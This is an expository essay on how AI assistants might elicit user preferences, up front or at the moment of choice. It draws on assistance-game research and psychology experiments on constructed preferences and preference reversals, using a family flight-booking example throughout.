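# Asking people what they want in advance or at the moment of choice

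## Two ways for an assistant to ask what someone wants

Preference elicitation means getting people to express what they want, whether through a survey, an interview, a choice between two samples, or any other procedure. Pollsters and market researchers have done this for decades. AI assistants now need to do it too, because people give them whole tasks and rarely describe those tasks in full.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book flights to Lisbon for a family of two adults and two children in the first week of August. She does not say how she weighs price against flight times, and the assistant cannot book well without knowing. It could ask her at the start, "Do you care more about price or comfort?" It could also search first and ask once it can show her two actual flights, one that leaves at 6:10 in the morning and costs the family £640, and another that leaves at 11:30 and costs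 £910.

An assistant can ask an up-front question before it starts work, whether or not the choice in question will ever arise. It can ask a situated question once the choice has arisen and the actual options and circumstances are present. An up-front question such as "Price or comfort?" is also abstract, because it is about general attributes or values and shows no actual options.

If she picks the 11:30 flight, the assistant learns that avoiding a dawn departure is worth at least £270 to her. If she says "comfort", it learns little more than which way she leans, and she may still be unwilling to pay £270 for a later flight.

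### Learning first, or learning while acting

Engineers call the assistant's problem reward uncertainty. A reward function is a rule that scores every outcome by how much the person wants it. Some of the rule is easy to guess, since nobody prefers to pay more for the same seat. The unknown part is one or more numbers, which researchers usually write as θ (theta). Let θ be the amount the user would pay to spare her family the dawn departure. The early flight then scores −640 − θ and the late one −910, so the late flight wins if θ is above £270. The assistant assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and updates them after every answer.

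"Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (Shah et al., 2020) compares two well-known designs for an assistant in this position. Shah later explained the paper on the podcast TalkRL.

In two-phase reward learning, the assistant first learns what the person wants and then acts on it. Shah described two separate modules. One interacts with the person and estimates their reward function, and this estimate may be a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The other takes the actions that score best on average under that estimate. Once the second module starts acting, the assistant can no longer ask the person questions.

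*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes a toy problem that shows what an assistant can lose when it can't ask at the moment of choice. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then acts once, alone, and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Fifty of each scores 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips score 90θ. So the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and otherwise 50 of each. Suppose that, after watching, the robot considers θ equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. It makes 50 of each and scores 50. If it could ask the human which value was right, it would score 81 either way, but the learning phase is over and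 it has no way to ask.

An assistance game is a formal model in which an assistant acts for a person whose goal it is unsure of, and may ask questions at any point. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the human as a second player in the same environment rather than an outside source of feedback. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal, θ, at the start. The assistant therefore benefits from learning about θ, and asking a question is one of its possible actions, like searching or booking.

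In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and out of reach, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so a robot in an assistance game can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then finish. The two-phase design cannot produce this plan. Starting on the crust makes sense only because the robot expects to learn something later, but the module that chooses actions does not account for any further learning. The module that learns does not account for which facts the plan will need.

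That second blind spot leads to silly questions. Shah imagined a household robot that asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers bear on her reward function, but only a robot that also predicts what it will be doing can tell that the question about aliens can wait. An assistant in an assistance game can also learn without asking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to help people build houses in Minecraft. It once made the walls too tall, saw the human break a block, and removed the rest of the extra height itself.

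An assistant in an assistance game can still ask everything at the start. Shah and his co-authors showed that the game is equivalent to reward learning if all communication must come before any action. The unrestricted game therefore includes every two-phase plan and many others, so an assistant that plays it perfectly does at least as well, by its own model, as one that asks first and then acts. Shah said that the paper concerns mathematically optimal agents and leaves aside how to build them. For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, which Laidlaw and colleagues say had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own Minecraft game has more than 10^400, and their assistant reduced the number of actions that human players needed in it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to assistants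 built on language models, which choose at each turn whether to ask or to act.

### Why put the questions together

An assistant might ask everything at the start mostly because it is convenient for the person, even though the wider design is at least as good on paper. A batch is a set of questions that someone answers in one sitting, and it has practical advantages that the pie example doesn't show.

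Asking all the questions together interrupts the person only once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an assistant separate penalties for notifying a person (κ) and for the time the answer takes (η). Six questions asked one at a time then add up to a penalty of 6κ + 6η. If one notification could carry all six, the penalty would fall to κ + 6η. The paper's model doesn't include this reduction, because it applies κ to each question and lets the person answer only one per period, but the reduction follows naturally from counting the two penalties separately. Fewer interruptions matter more to someone who oversees several assistants. The paper describes two coding agents that stopped at the same time to consult the same person, one about which time zone defines a business day and the other about whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

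Asking all its questions in one batch also lets the assistant work alone afterwards. A user who answers questions about flights, hotel and car hire over breakfast can go into a meeting and come back to a finished booking. If the assistant saves its questions for later, it may find two good fares during the meeting and be unable to ask which one the user prefers.

The answers are on record, so the user can read and correct them, and the assistant can check each booking against them. If it books a dawn flight, both can see why. A record can also spare the user later questions. Wang and colleagues model agents that search old material before they ask. For example, an agent buying supplies finds a delivery requirement in a previous order and doesn't need to ask the manager.

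Some commercial products already come close to the two-phase design. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus as systems that talk with shoppers to find out what they want, search, and then write a report of recommendations. The shopper still picks from the report, though, and so makes one choice with real products in view.

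When an assistant asks its questions in advance, some may turn out not to matter. If only one airline flies to Lisbon on the right day, the user didn't need to weigh price against comfort. That wastes only a few seconds, which is hardly a reason to give up batching. A more serious worry is that answers given in advance might be worse.

### Three differences inside one contrast

If an experiment found that people give worse answers to abstract up-front questions than to situated ones, it would be hard to say why, because the two kinds of question differ in three ways. They differ in concreteness, since the user sees two fares in a situated question and two nouns in an abstract one. They differ in distance, the time between the answer and the event it concerns. They usually also differ in batching, because up-front questions tend to come in a group and situated questions one at a time.

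*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed from the instructions, flags an "upfront question dump" when an assistant asks at least three questions, all within the first tenth of its run and with no exploration in between. This flag combines the number of questions, their early timing, and the lack of anything to show the user yet. Another flag marks questions that come after the assistant needed the answer. Both are sensible warnings about an assistant's conduct, but neither isolates what a person would find hard about answering.

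The three can come apart, and the trip shows how. Leave batching aside for a moment:

| | In general terms | With options shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant starts work | "Do you care more about price or comfort?" | "Flights like yours often cost about £650 at dawn and £900 at midday. Which would you take?" |
| When the choice has arisen | "I have found several flights. Should I go for price or comfort?" | "The 6:10 costs £640 and the 11:30 costs £910. Which shall I book?" |

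The top right cell, an early question with realistic options, is the most interesting for anyone who wants to keep the convenience of a batch. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends something similar, advising designers to let people react to concrete examples, compare alternatives and revise earlier answers before a system commits to costly actions. This advice is a practical lesson from the project, which is weaker support than a head-to-head test.

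The mistake in the bottom left cell is easy to make, though it looks perverse for an assistant to have the fares and not show them. The coding agent asked about coupons in the middle of the work, but it asked for a general rule covering all the shop's future orders and didn't mention any particular customer's basket.

People seem to want different questions at different moments. In a user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose which reply they would like from a recommender system. Early in a conversation, most chose questions about attributes. Questions about particular items became more popular as participants' wishes grew more definite, and overtook attribute questions in the later stages. These results show which questions people like to receive, but do not establish that attribute questions drew out better answers early on.

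Either kind of question in the table can be asked alone or in a batch. An assistant can ask a single abstract question at the start, or it can hold its flight, hotel and car choices until Sunday evening and present them together, with prices. Situated questions can also pile up into an unplanned batch when several agents are waiting for one person.

A situated question about a purchase can still come long before the experience. The user who compares the two fares in March is about to book but won't hear the alarm clock for another five months.

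Separating these differences matters because each calls for a different remedy. If up-front questions work poorly because they are abstract, an assistant can show sample fares and keep asking its questions in one batch. If they work poorly because the choice is still far off, sample fares won't help much and the assistant has to wait. If people tire or grow careless over a long list, a shorter list would do.

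### A goal that stays put

Formal models of asking offer little help here, because they commonly treat the person as having a fixed goal and reporting it equally well at any time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent the goal as "static reward parameters, only observed by" the human, who sees them before the first move. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues draw the user's intent once, before the conversation begins, and in their experiments a language model that has been told the intent plays the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot does not. In the model of Wang and colleagues, any answer from the person is correct.

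Experiments on timing can also assume that a person's answer would be the same whenever they were asked. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an assistant's instructions and then supplied it at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through the task. The supplied text was always the true answer. Holding the answer constant is a good way to measure how much use an assistant can still make of it, but it leaves out the possibility that a real person would have answered differently at 10 per cent and at 70.

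Wang and colleagues have good reason to simplify like this, because they want to study timing and the limits of human attention separately from reliability. But the simplification has consequences for design. Saracay and colleagues point out that if users can answer any question at any moment, an assistant's best strategy is to bombard them with questions at the start. In their tests, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. The simplification also implies that asking "price or comfort?" and showing the two fares on the screen measure the same preference, one more coarsely than the other, and that an assistant should use whichever takes less effort.

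A few models drop part of the assumption. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models people who are still learning which options they like by trying them. In its simulations, an assistant that ignored this learning could leave people worse off than having no assistant. Saracay and colleagues' simulated shoppers start with only some preferences and form more as the assistant shows examples and explains technical features. But each shopper has a target item from the start, and a preference never changes once formed.

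Psychologists who study constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, would question whether asking measures a preference that already exists. If they are right, the user booking Lisbon may have no value of θ to report until she sees £640 next to £910, and the way the assistant asks may affect that value.

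## How people form a preference when they are asked

To find out how its user feels about dawn departures, the assistant could show her the 6:10 flight at £640 and a later one at £910 and ask which to book, or it could ask how much extra she would pay to avoid leaving at 6:10. If she already has a value of θ and reports it both times, the two answers should agree. If she books the later flight for £270 more, she should name a figure of at least £270, and if she names £150, she should take the early one.

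Economists who infer what people want from what they buy, or from what they say they would pay, assume that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. They call this assumption procedure invariance. It holds for physical measurement, where someone can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite pans of a balance, or by weighing each on a sliding scale and comparing the readings, and get the same result. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of experiments that he and others had run since the 1960s, uses this comparison to show how strange the findings about preferences are. People often favor one option when they compare two directly and the other when they value each separately.

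### The casino bets

The best-known disagreement comes from a game that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. They ran it on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players gambled with their own money and could value their chips at up to five dollars each, but nobody went above 25 cents. Forty-four players finished at least one game, which took between one and four hours.

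One pair of bets looked like this:

- The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets pay 9 chips on average (11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 for the safe bet, 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 for the long shot), so a player could reasonably prefer either.

Players began by choosing one bet from each pair and playing it. Later they saw every bet again, one at a time, and named the lowest price in chips at which they would sell it. The wheel then produced an offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the player had to play it. Players gain nothing by bluffing, because a price above what the bet is worth to them makes them refuse good offers, and a price below it makes them accept bad ones.

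Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet then put a higher price on the long shot. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81 per cent). They did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, in only 25 of 255 cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable rate of careless error would produce such a lopsided pattern.

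### Why a price and a choice disagree

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) proposes that people who have to price a bet in chips start with the number of chips they could win, because it is in the same units as the answer. They then lower that number to account for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. The price of a long shot that could win 79 chips therefore stays too high, while the price of a safe bet that could win 12 can be too high by less. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

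The casino game also included losing bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones. These help to rule out the explanation that players asked for too much, either to bargain or because they enjoyed playing. A player with that habit would also offer too little to escape the losing long shots. Instead, players seem to have started from the large amount they could lose and offered too much. They chose the losing long shot over its partner 112 times, and in 85 of those cases they later gave the partner the better price. This evidence is a little weaker, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to drop 182 of the 530 pairs of prices for losing bets, mostly where a player treated one bet in the pair as good and the other as bad.

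Slovic and his colleagues later generalized the idea and called it compatibility: a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. They tested this by replacing the money prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, so that people answering in dollars had no dollar prize to start from. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The effect also occurs without gambles. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher cash price on the later one.

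Some people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. To find the source of this inconsistency, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a sure sum of money to the options. Suppose a player chooses the safe bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 20. The experimenter then offers a choice between the long shot and 12 chips for certain. A player who takes the 12 chips has refused a bet they priced at 20, so their price was too high for their choices. Overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two thirds of these reversals. Only a tenth came from circular choices, in which players preferred the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the safe bet. But Slovic warns that "overpriced" does not mean "wrong". It means only that the price is higher than the person's choices imply, and either the price or the choices could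 be closer to what the person wants.

Choices are also biased. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and two thirds chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People who choose can settle the matter with a good reason, such as "it saves more lives", while people who fill in a number have to decide how much money saving a life is worth.

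The same thing could happen with the Lisbon flights. Asking the user for a figure in pounds may draw her attention to the fare, while asking her to choose between two flights may draw it to whichever feature she thinks matters most. Nobody booked a flight in these experiments, so we can't use them to estimate how big the gap would be. But if she picks the 11:30, she may still name less than £270 when the assistant asks for a figure.

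### Economists try to remove the effect

Many economists hoped that the reversals were caused only by the way psychologists ran their experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 objections. For example, people might have had too little money at stake, liked both bets equally but had no way to say so, treated the price question as haggling, or behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. To test these objections, they offered special incentives, let people declare themselves indifferent, checked for bargaining and put economists in charge, but to their surprise the reversals remained.

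Another group of economists raised the payoffs and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. This made reversals somewhat less common, but they still occurred often.

The inconsistency can cost people money. A player might prefer the safe bet but value it at 8 chips and the long shot at 20. An experimenter could sell the player the long shot for 20 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for 8. The player would lose 12 chips without placing a bet, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers through trades like these.

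### Answers that people assemble on the spot

Slovic concluded from this work that, when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people put their preferences together while answering rather than reading them off a "master list". They may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think up extra considerations until one option is clearly best. His examples include jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments. A family trip with two small children to a city the user has never visited is a similar kind of choice.

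*Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how questions can shape the answers of people who don't know what they want, although researchers usually think of questions as neutral tools for drawing out existing opinions. A confusing question produces random answers, and one that hints at the right answer produces biased ones. A question can also suggest that people's views are clearer than they are, which makes their answers too extreme. "Do you care more about price or comfort?" can have this last effect, because a user who leans slightly towards comfort has to choose one, and the assistant then records "comfort" without noting that the preference was slight.

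However, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012), by the same researchers, describes people as constructing specific preferences from more basic values. The Lisbon user presumably knows, before anyone asks, that she wants the children to be rested and doesn't want to waste money, but she may not have decided how much extra she would pay for them to be rested.

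People tend to rank issues in a fairly similar order even when the question changes. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) discusses a survey of 1,441 museum visitors about 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatens the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said how much they would pay towards a remedy. Others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for the remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four methods put the issues in similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Kahneman and his co-authors think that all four express the same underlying attitude, a liking or disliking, and that dollar amounts measure it least precisely. The correlations are between group averages, so they don't show how consistent any one visitor was. Still, they suggest that the rough order of what people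 care about is a more reliable guide for an assistant than a figure like £270.

If people partly form their preferences while being asked, the person asking is partly responsible for the result. Slovic quotes colleagues who think a survey designer should be an architect of people's values rather than an archaeologist who digs them up. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty for doctors, who help form a patient's preference when they explain the options and ask the patient to decide, and who have to do so without dominating the patient. An assistant that decides which two flights to show is in much the same position.

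### When preferences stop shifting

People don't work out their preferences afresh every time they buy a pint of milk, so those preferences must settle at some point. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied what kind of experience settles them. They used unpleasant noises because they needed something that nobody had preferences about yet.

Their first study had 84 students, who earned points for listening to sounds a bit like an emergency broadcast alert. Each sound had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, and louder sounds generally earned more. The students first went through 20 trials, and Hoeffler and Ariely divided them into four groups with different kinds of experience:

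| Group | What the students did in the first 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Information | Read descriptions of sounds without hearing them |
| Trial | Read each description and heard the sound |
| Easy choice | Chose between two sounds that differed only in points, then heard their choice |
| Hard choice | Chose between sounds that involved a real trade-off, then heard their choice |

An easy choice might be between 0.15 and 0.13 points for the same sound. A hard one might be between 0.15 points for a six-second sound and 0.40 points for a louder one of the same length.

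After that, every student compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, they moved a pointer to show which sound they preferred and how strongly, then heard the one they had picked. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds by how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation each time a student had chosen a sound but later gave it fewer points than the alternative, so fewer violations meant more stable preferences.

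According to the abstract, preferences stabilised fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly in any planned comparison between groups. The claim rests on how violations changed over the 45 pairs. They showed no significant trend in the hard-choice group but fell significantly in the other three groups (in the trial group, from 35 to 21 per cent). This suggests that the hard-choice students had already done most of their learning in the first 20 trials, and that the other groups caught up once they had to make hard choices too.

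The students who had started with easy choices, however, expressed the strongest preferences, and those who had started with hard choices expressed weaker ones. Hoeffler and Ariely had expected the reverse. Students who had only listened to sounds also began confidently, then grew less sure as they faced the trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that easy choices gave people a false sense that they knew what they wanted.

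In Hoeffler and Ariely's second study, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as microwaves, running shoes and bicycles. Half chose one product from each pair, and half only read about them. All of them then rated the importance of each feature and marked a range of ratings around it that they would also accept. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, though the difference was only marginally significant. After a third product appeared, the ranges narrowed for students who had only read but hardly changed for those who had chosen. Hoeffler and Ariely infer that a single choice had already partly settled the students' preferences. However, the students were answering for the average student, and the ranges measure how sure they felt, not how consistently they chose.

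The third study asked 39 students for their own preferences. Each student chose among three microwaves 12 times, then rated all six models in the set. As they went on, they became quicker and surer of how much each feature mattered. In the first half, 60 per cent of their choices were of an oven they later rated below another on offer, and in the second half 49 per cent were. If their choices had been unrelated to their ratings, the figure would have been about two thirds, so they started only slightly better than chance.

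The violation counts have a weakness, because Hoeffler and Ariely compared every choice with ratings that students gave at the end of the session. If a student's taste drifted during the session, the later choices would match those ratings better than the early ones, and the student would appear to be settling on a preference. The casino experiments also suggest that choices and ratings will differ somewhat even in people with stable tastes.

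Even so, the three studies make it plausible that practice with real trade-offs helps. Hoeffler and Ariely use the example of buying a pushchair. A first-time parent doesn't know whether a heavy one will be sturdy or awkward, while a parent who has owned a heavy one wants a light one and can say how much that matters. By the same logic, the assistant should learn more from a request for "comfort" when it comes from someone who has taken two children on a 6 a.m. flight. But the students heard each sound as soon as they chose it, while someone who books a holiday months ahead has to wait much longer for feedback.

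### Discovered, inherent or constructed

Plott, whose experiments had failed to get rid of the reversals, later offered a more hopeful account, the "discovered preference" hypothesis (1996). On this view people do have preferences, but their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are poor because they need practice, feedback and a reason to think before they find out what they prefer.

Markets provide some of the best evidence for Plott's view. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. One of these experiments is reported in Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015), who attribute reversals to the form of the answer together with randomness in people's choices, say only that Cox and Grether reduced them.

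It is less clear what the traders learned. They may have discovered how much they had valued each bet all along, or they may have learned that inconsistency loses money and brought their prices and choices into line in whatever way was easiest. Someone who prefers the safe bet but prices the long shot higher can become consistent by lowering that price or by switching to the long shot, and either change avoids the penalty. A family holiday also lacks the conditions that worked in the laboratory, since few people book the same trip 40 times with a penalty for each contradiction.

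The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defends a related idea, that people have inherent preferences. These dispositions exist before anyone asks about them, and people may not notice them until they find something that suits them. When someone tries mango for the first time and loves it, that reaction doesn't come from how a question was worded. Hoeffler and Ariely use beer to question a simple version of this view, in which people learn by trial and error what they liked all along. Most people say they liked light, sweet beers at first, while experienced drinkers tend to prefer bitter ones. Here, experience seems to have changed people's tastes as well as revealed them.

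The disagreement is about whether people who start by considering different things arrive at the same preferences. If people discover preferences they already have, a traveller who starts by thinking about fares and one who starts by thinking about sleep should give similar answers after enough practice, provided they have the same underlying tastes. If people construct their preferences, the starting point may have a lasting effect. Hoeffler and Ariely measured whether each student's ratings agreed with their own later ones. Both sides would expect that agreement to improve with practice, so it does not distinguish between the two views.

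### Weak preferences, absent ones and the effect of wording

Developers of language models now face the same problem on a large scale. They train models on people's ratings of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers have worked hard on combining these ratings but much less on asking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

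An unstable answer might be one of several things. A constructed preference is weak but real. Someone who picks reply A over reply B in 75 per cent of contexts leans towards A, and a model can usefully learn that. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted their answers to the same questions later. A third possibility is that the answer follows surface features such as wording or the order of the options.

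In one data set, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers sorted the cases partly by content, and they admit that the categories overlap.

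To study the effect of wording, the researchers used a second data set in which people rated how harmful various requests were. Among pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request phrased in terms of maximising power output. Some of that gap may come from more than style, since a person could think the second request had a different purpose.

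An assistant that books trips would need to handle these cases differently. If the user has no view about which of two identical car-hire desks to use, her answer is noise, and the assistant should pick one itself. If she has a weak preference about departure times, the assistant should treat her answer as useful but tentative. And if she says "comfort" to mean legroom and the assistant takes it to mean a late start, she could give the same answer every time and still get the wrong flight. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question can't expose this kind of misunderstanding.

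### Later answers are constructed too

Because people form preferences as they answer, they can give inconsistent answers even when the real options are in front of them. The casino players had the real bets in front of them both times, could see every chance and payoff, and had their own money at stake, yet they still contradicted themselves, so neither timing nor abstraction can explain the gap. Likewise, if an assistant waits to ask until the Lisbon user is looking at two real fares, the answer may still depend on how it asks, which flights it has left out, or whether a £1,400 fare is at the top of the list.

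The research undermines the assumption, made in most formal models, that a person's goal is fixed. If she says "price" at breakfast and picks the £910 flight at noon, the assistant can't assume that she made a mistake in the morning or has since changed her mind, because she may not have worked out until noon how much price mattered to her compared with other things. The assistant should therefore keep a wide range of possible values for θ after an abstract answer, and a narrower one if she has made the same trade-off many times. It shouldn't narrow the range just because she sounds sure, since Hoeffler and Ariely's students were very confident after a run of easy choices.

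The findings about the same students also give a reason to ask early. If practice with hard trade-offs helps people settle what they want, an assistant could provide some of that practice before it starts work. Whether the later answer is better than the earlier one depends on what the answer is for.

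## What makes one answer better than another

At breakfast the assistant asks the Lisbon user whether she cares more about price or comfort, and she says "comfort". By noon it has found a third flight, in addition to the 6:10 at £640 and the 11:30 at £910. The new one costs the family £480, but it leaves at 22:50 and lands at 1:40 in the morning. She looks at the three fares and picks the night flight. Was "comfort" a bad answer?

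It is hard to say what makes one answer better than another, because the person may have had no settled preference for her answer to match. Someone designing an assistant still has to judge answers, and could reasonably use any of five standards. A good answer might be one that stays the same when the assistant asks again, predicts what the person later chooses, predicts how satisfied she will be, has her endorsement after informed reflection, or lets the assistant act correctly.

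### Five standards for one booking

Stability is the easiest to check, since the assistant only has to repeat the question. If she says "price" at lunch without having learned anything new, neither answer is worth much. But an answer can also be stable without reflecting a value the person holds. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, people rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 of the larger loss and 0.89 of the smaller one, and across 34 causes of death the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.94. Converted into money, their answers differed by a factor of about 100. Gregory and his co-authors allow for other explanations but suspect that people knew which deaths they found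 worse and had no dollar figure in mind.

A changed answer can be sensible. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that people who lack information look for clues in how a question is worded, and that these clues are often good. For example, speakers tend to quote a new treatment's survival rate, rather than its death rate, when more patients survive than under the old treatment. A listener who responds favourably to "90 per cent survive" is therefore using real information. The paper proposes judging preferences by whether they change in line with what the person has reason to believe, rather than by whether they stay the same across contexts. By that test, a user who says "price" and then switches to "comfort" on learning that the cheap flight lands at 1:40 is being reasonable.

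Judged by her later choice, "comfort" was a poor answer, because she picked the cheapest flight. The assistant can check this with no extra work, since it sees the booking.

Satisfaction takes longer to measure, because the assistant has to wait until August. The traveller can then report only on the flight she took, and a three-hour delay or a lost pushchair will affect her report even if she chose well.

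Informed reflection requires the assistant to know what she would say if she knew the landing time and the price of a taxi at that hour, and had thought it over. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss this as a target for AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and consider it a partial solution. It suits people who are still learning what they want, because a system could try to infer what they would come to want. But the system may infer wrongly, and even real reflection can fail to settle a choice, because people sometimes find two options good in such different ways that neither is better, yet the two aren't equal either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect less trouble with travel plans, where people often know how to weigh time against comfort. Timothy Wilson and colleagues also reported in 1993 that thinking about their reasons can make people less satisfied with what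 they then choose.

Finally, an answer should let the assistant book the right flight. "Comfort" fails here if the user and the assistant mean different things by it. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick (1999), in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, warn that people who misunderstand or mistrust an offer may evaluate a different offer from the one they were given. How precise the answer must be depends on the fares. If the 11:30 cost only £10 more than the 6:10, it would be enough to know that "comfort" meant a later start. If the gap were £270, the assistant would need a rough idea of how much the user would pay for that. Gregory and colleagues report that different methods of valuing the same environmental resource agree to within about 50 per cent either way. If the user's figures were that rough, "£400 to avoid the dawn flight" could mean anything from £200 to £600, which would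 be precise enough to decide over a gap of £100 but not one of £270.

Correct action is an incomplete standard, though, because people need one of the other standards to decide which flight was the correct one to book.

### A cheap flight and a bad night

Suppose a user says at breakfast that something other than price matters most for her family's flight, but at noon she books the cheaper one. It lands at 1:40, the children cry through passport control, and she wishes she had paid for the 11:30. If the best answer is the one that predicts her later choice, she should have said "price" at breakfast. If it is the one that leaves her most satisfied on arrival, her breakfast answer was right and her noon choice was a mistake. Asking her more questions wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about which moment should count.

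There is a case for following her choice. It is on record, it costs her real money, and an adult is entitled to book a night flight. When the assistant has to book while she is in a meeting, it is reasonable for it to guess what she would have picked.

Judging answers only by how well they match later choices assumes that the moment of choice is right. Suppose researchers ask travellers at breakfast what they want, ask them again at noon with the fares on the screen, and score both sets of answers by how well they match the flights people book at noon. The noon answers get full marks because they are the bookings, and the breakfast answers can at best tie. The experiment would show how far early answers differ from later choices, which is worth knowing. But the scores would be the same even if the travellers had been calm and far-sighted at breakfast, and hungry and tempted by a low fare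 at noon.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a similar complaint about AI training. They draw on an analysis by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that each common method favours the preferences people have at a particular moment. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, training on human ratings favours what people think after the interaction, and recommender systems favour immediate engagement. Satisfaction also favours a particular moment. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement by how a whole course of events looks in hindsight, given the preferences a person holds at some end date, T, and they acknowledge that the result depends on T. If T is set at the taxi rank, the user regrets the night flight, but if it is set a month later, she may mostly remember the boat trip that the savings paid for.

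### Judging an answer by how it came about

Researchers usually validate a measure by comparing it with something they already trust. Gregory and colleagues point out that this is impossible when valuing a polluted lake, because it has no market price. Flights do have prices, but the assistant can't learn from any market price what a rested family is worth to this user. Gregory and colleagues also hold that people form a monetary value for such things only when asked for one. They therefore propose judging an answer by the process that produced it.

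This is where the comparison with architects and archaeologists comes from. An archaeologist can be wrong about what is in the ground. An architect can't make that mistake, but has to follow rules because a building can fall down. Gregory and his co-authors want people who elicit values to work like architects and build "a defensible expression of value".

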